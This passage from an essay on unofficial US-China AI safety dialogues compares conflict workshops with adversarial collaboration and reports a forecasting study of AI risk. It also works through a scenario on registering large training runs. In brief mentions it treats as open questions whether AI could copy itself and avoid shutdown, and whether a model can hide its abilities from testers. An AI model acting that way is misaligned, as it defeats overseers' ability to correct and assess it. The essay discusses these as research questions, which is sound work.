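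Whenever a proposal depends on the dispute over chips, it would be enough for the scientists to stop and write that down. They do not need to resolve the dispute, and most have no special knowledge that would help. Writing the note takes a few minutes, and it lets outsiders see that the scientists set a disagreement aside, instead of leaving an omission that outsiders cannot interpret.

### Reaching the people who decide

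Retired generals and former officials often have the access to leaders that Kelman wanted, without having to defend a ministry's position. The American team talked to Pentagon officials before the meeting in Thailand and planned to report back afterward. One participant thought AI would probably not have been on the agenda when Biden met Xi in November 2023 if earlier unofficial talks had not made officials comfortable with a complicated subject. He had taken part in such talks, so this is a claim about his own influence, but unofficial talks could plausibly have this effect.

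AI scientists have a different kind of access. A senior researcher at an American company may never have met a cabinet secretary, but she can talk to the executive who decides whether to release a model next month. That executive matters more than any official for some proposals, such as running a new safety test, but can do very little about others, such as an international inspection. A facilitator would therefore need to match the participants to the proposal. The 2023 Geneva talks included American companies but not their government, and Chinese state-backed institutions but not the big Chinese companies, so neither side could have said much about whether its whole country would carry out an idea.

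Guest and colleagues recommend making sure participants understand how little influence some of them have. Otherwise, if a researcher endorses longer testing and her company then releases a model early, the others may think she deceived them. Kelman's participants risked a bad reception at home because they had softened toward an enemy. A scientist faces a milder form of that risk, but she also risks losing the trust of the other participants.

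### Unequal delegations

Workshops give both sides equal rights in the discussion, even when one side has more power outside it. This premise of equality holds better in some respects for American and Chinese scientists, who are much closer in professional standing than Israelis and Palestinians were in power. They publish at the same conferences and can judge one another's work.

The participants are not equally free to speak. Guest and colleagues expect that Chinese participants' closer ties to their government may limit what they can say, and that this will affect how others interpret their words. An American's criticism of Washington shows little more than that she is free to criticize it. If a Chinese colleague stays silent about Beijing, nobody can tell whether he agrees with his government. A show of hands will therefore not produce comparable answers from the two groups.

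Language adds to this, because the discussion is usually in English. Shanahan told DefenseScoop that the Chinese and Americans had been talking past each other about autonomous weapons and realized their definitions differed only when both sides put them in writing. In *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, Xiao and Zhu also consider clarifying key terms a good task for unofficial meetings. Written answers help both less fluent and more cautious participants, particularly if the facilitator collects them anonymously.

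Inviting people from other countries is the usual remedy for a two-sided dispute. Guest and colleagues recommend it but point out that most countries with leading AI experts are American allies, so the dialogue can look like many countries against one. Participants from neutral countries would correct this. They could also object when both powers agree on something that would harm a third country.

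### A method for researchers who disagree

Conflict workshops are for people who disagree as members of groups. For scientific disagreements between researchers, psychologists have a method called adversarial collaboration. Scholars with rival theories design a study together, agree on what each theory predicts, and publish the result jointly, often with a neutral colleague as arbiter. Participants represent a hypothesis rather than a nation, so this method seems a more natural choice for scientists.

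The best-known attempt to use it on AI risk took place in April and May 2023. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the organizers recruited 11 specialists who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 people who were skeptical. Nine of the skeptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and the other two were specialists.

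For eight weeks the participants read background material, wrote forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. They also looked for what the organizers called cruxes, questions that would be answered by about 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds the most. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

| Median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
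|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The worried group's final estimate was still more than 160 times the skeptics'. Many participants also said that something other than the project's arguments had changed their estimates.

The organizers considered four explanations for the disagreement. They found moderate evidence against blaming a lack of effort or mutual understanding, since both groups could summarize the opposing arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years explained little. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The organizers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between the groups by only about 5 percent on average, or roughly one percentage point.

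The other two explanations had more support. The groups had very different expectations about the long run. Both thought that AI would probably outperform people at most economically important mental work by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Their estimates of the chance of some severe harm from AI within the next thousand years were much closer, at 40 and 30 percent.

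This disagreement came from different habits of thought. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The worried group started from what has happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived. No laboratory can test either starting point this year. The participants also said they would take it seriously if people in their own group changed their minds. This recalls Haas's point that experts keep one another from changing their views, which helps a network keep its message but makes it harder to tell whether the message is right.

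The exercise had weaknesses. It had only 22 participants, the staff of its funder, Open Philanthropy, helped find the worried ones, and the groups differed in profession as well as opinion. It also did not test the effect of national rivalry, but it shows that people can divide this sharply without rival governments being involved. A dialogue that invites only scientists who already fear extreme risks excludes this disagreement from the start. Its joint statement shows that worried American and Chinese scientists agree with each other, but it may show little about American and Chinese scientists in general.

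Later results have not settled the argument. In an earlier, larger tournament in 2022, with 169 participants, both specialists and superforecasters underestimated AI's progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6 percent. AI did reach that level by then. But across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. People who forecast well did not lean toward either view of the long-term risk, so the scores could not be used to decide which group to believe about 2100.

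Experts and superforecasters agree more about smaller disasters. In a separate survey in May and June 2026, the institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62 percent and the median superforecaster at 70 percent. These were different people answering a different question, so the results do not show that the skeptics of 2023 had changed their minds. But they do suggest that people who doubt AI will end civilization could join a dialogue and still find plenty to work on.

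In 2025, members of two rival groups of forecasters wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk. One group had predicted that AI would transform the world within about a decade, and the other expected it to spread gradually, as electricity did. At a workshop that July, some of them had looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The article lists eleven points of agreement, including that outside auditors should regularly test advanced systems. Under several points, they also state where they still differ and who holds which view. For example, both groups expected AI to reach expert scores on most existing tests soon, but they disagreed about how much those scores would mean in real work.

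People who have been through adversarial collaborations generally recommend them. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 projects. Few had abandoned their original theories, but many understood the problem better. Most found the work harder than usual but rated the result highly, and serious quarrels were rare. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider." Isch and colleagues heard from nobody who had quit such a project, so their findings are probably too favorable. Tetlock also helped run the exercise on AI risk.

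Much of the dispute about AI concerns events that no experiment can yet produce. *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (2026) offers a five-step procedure for disputes about ideas, in which an advocate defends a theory and a critic attacks it. The collaboration succeeds if it produces an insight that goes well beyond the existing literature, such as a new objection or a revised version of the theory, even if nobody changes their mind. If an AI dialogue adopted the same standard, its organizers would have less reason to look for wording that everyone can sign.

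In such a meeting, adversarial collaboration would suit a question like whether a model can hide its abilities from a tester, because rivals can agree in advance what result would count against them. It would not help them decide how many chips China ought to have. The workshop was designed for conflicts of that kind, but it needs people who can speak for those involved. Many AI safety proposals contain both kinds of question in one sentence.

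### Registering large training runs

In the 2024 Beijing statement, as quoted by IDAIS, scientists asked governments to introduce "domestic registration for AI models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds". Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. They wanted the register to give governments "visibility into the most advanced AI in their borders" and a way to stop the distribution and use of dangerous models.

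Suppose a facilitator spends an afternoon on this sentence with a mixed group of scientists. She asks them four questions: who sets the threshold, who inspects, who sees the register, and who loses? Working alone, each scientist writes down their own answers and how they think most people from the other country will answer. She can then sort the results.

| Answers from the two countries | Guesses about the other side | What the group has found |
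|---|---|---|
| The same | Right or wrong | Agreement on this point |
| Different | Mostly right | A known disagreement, which they can discuss or set aside |
| Different | Mostly wrong | A masked disagreement |

No one outside the room in Beijing knows how the real signatories would have answered, so the difficulties described below are guesses.

Under the statement, governments would register models domestically but also adopt "globally aligned requirements". One reader could take this to mean that each government sets its own registration threshold, and another that all governments use the same one. The word "or" between compute and capability also leaves open which of the two the threshold should measure. A company knows roughly how much compute a training run will need before it starts, so a compute threshold can give a regulator advance notice. The company can measure the model's capabilities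 only during or after training.

The choice also affects who has to register. An American company might train a model with 300 units of computing, while a Chinese company gets the same abilities from 80 because its engineers have had to make do with fewer chips. A threshold of 100 units would cover only the American model, while a threshold of 50 would cover both, along with some weaker models from smaller companies. A center at Fudan University describes a similar concern in Washington, that Chinese companies could narrow the gap through better engineering. A model that learned from a stronger model's answers could also stay under the threshold.

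Scientists can settle part of this. They can agree on how to count computing, including whether to count failed runs and the computing used to produce another model's answers. They could also test how well computing predicts dangerous abilities, and an adversarial collaboration would be a good way to do it. But they cannot calculate how many harmless models it is worth registering to catch one dangerous one.

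In their sentence on registration, the scientists did not specify who would inspect. Elsewhere in the statement they proposed an international audit of each country's rules, which is different from checking whether a company has reported all its training runs. An American might assume that a register is worthless unless foreigners can check it. A Chinese participant might fear that inspectors would count the chips in each data center and that Washington would use the count to enforce its export controls. If both know this and decide to leave it unresolved, they have set the disagreement aside, but if they simply write "appropriate verification", they have masked it, as the experts of 1958 did when they wrote that a control body "can send an inspection group".

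**Who sees the register?** A government would see the entries for AI "in their borders", but that phrase is ambiguous when a Chinese company rents chips in a Malaysian data center. One reader may think the run belongs in Malaysia's register because the machines are there, and another that it belongs in China's because the company is Chinese. Both could be reading in good faith, and they might never discover the difference unless someone asked about a case like this. The difference matters a great deal to Washington, which now restricts such rentals. The statement also doesn't say whether the two governments would show each other their registers or whether the public would see any of them.

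**Who loses?** Asking this can reveal what the other questions miss, because two people can choose the same threshold for good technical reasons without noticing whom it burdens. Companies above the threshold would have more paperwork and might have to reveal trade secrets to officials. Companies that publish their models would have the most to fear if officials could stop distribution. Smaller countries' access to markets could depend on standards that the two powers had written. Most of the professors who signed would lose nothing, because their own experiments are too small to reach the threshold.

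The group could then attach a short record of dissent to its recommendation. For this imaginary afternoon, it might read:

- We agree that governments should know about the largest training runs on their territory in advance, and we agree on how to count computing.
- We disagree about the threshold. Some of us prefer computing because a regulator can apply it before training starts. Others think it would miss efficient models and want a test of abilities as well.
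- We disagree about foreign inspection. Those who oppose it fear that inspectors would help to enforce export controls. We did not discuss those controls, but any decision on inspection will depend on them.
- We found that we had understood "in their borders" differently. We have not decided where a company should register a run that it carries out abroad.

An official who dislikes the proposal can quote the disagreements in a record like this and ignore the rest, and journalists may report a split where they would have reported a consensus. The record could also identify a participant to his government, for example by attributing an unwelcome opinion to "a Chinese academic" when the other three Chinese participants work for state institutions. It should therefore give the reasons for each position and leave out names and nationalities. Even then, a participant may say nothing for fear that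 colleagues will recognize his argument, so the facilitator would have to let people remove a point before publication.

Scholars who disagree already publish in similar ways. One participant in Isch and colleagues' survey mentioned leaving "areas of open disagreement" in the joint paper. Members of the American and Chinese delegations to the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue have published signed contributions side by side in Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. This format lets each side use its own words but identifies every contributor. Signing suits former officials who are used to defending a position in public, but a young researcher who hopes to work in both countries would probably be safer with the unsigned version.
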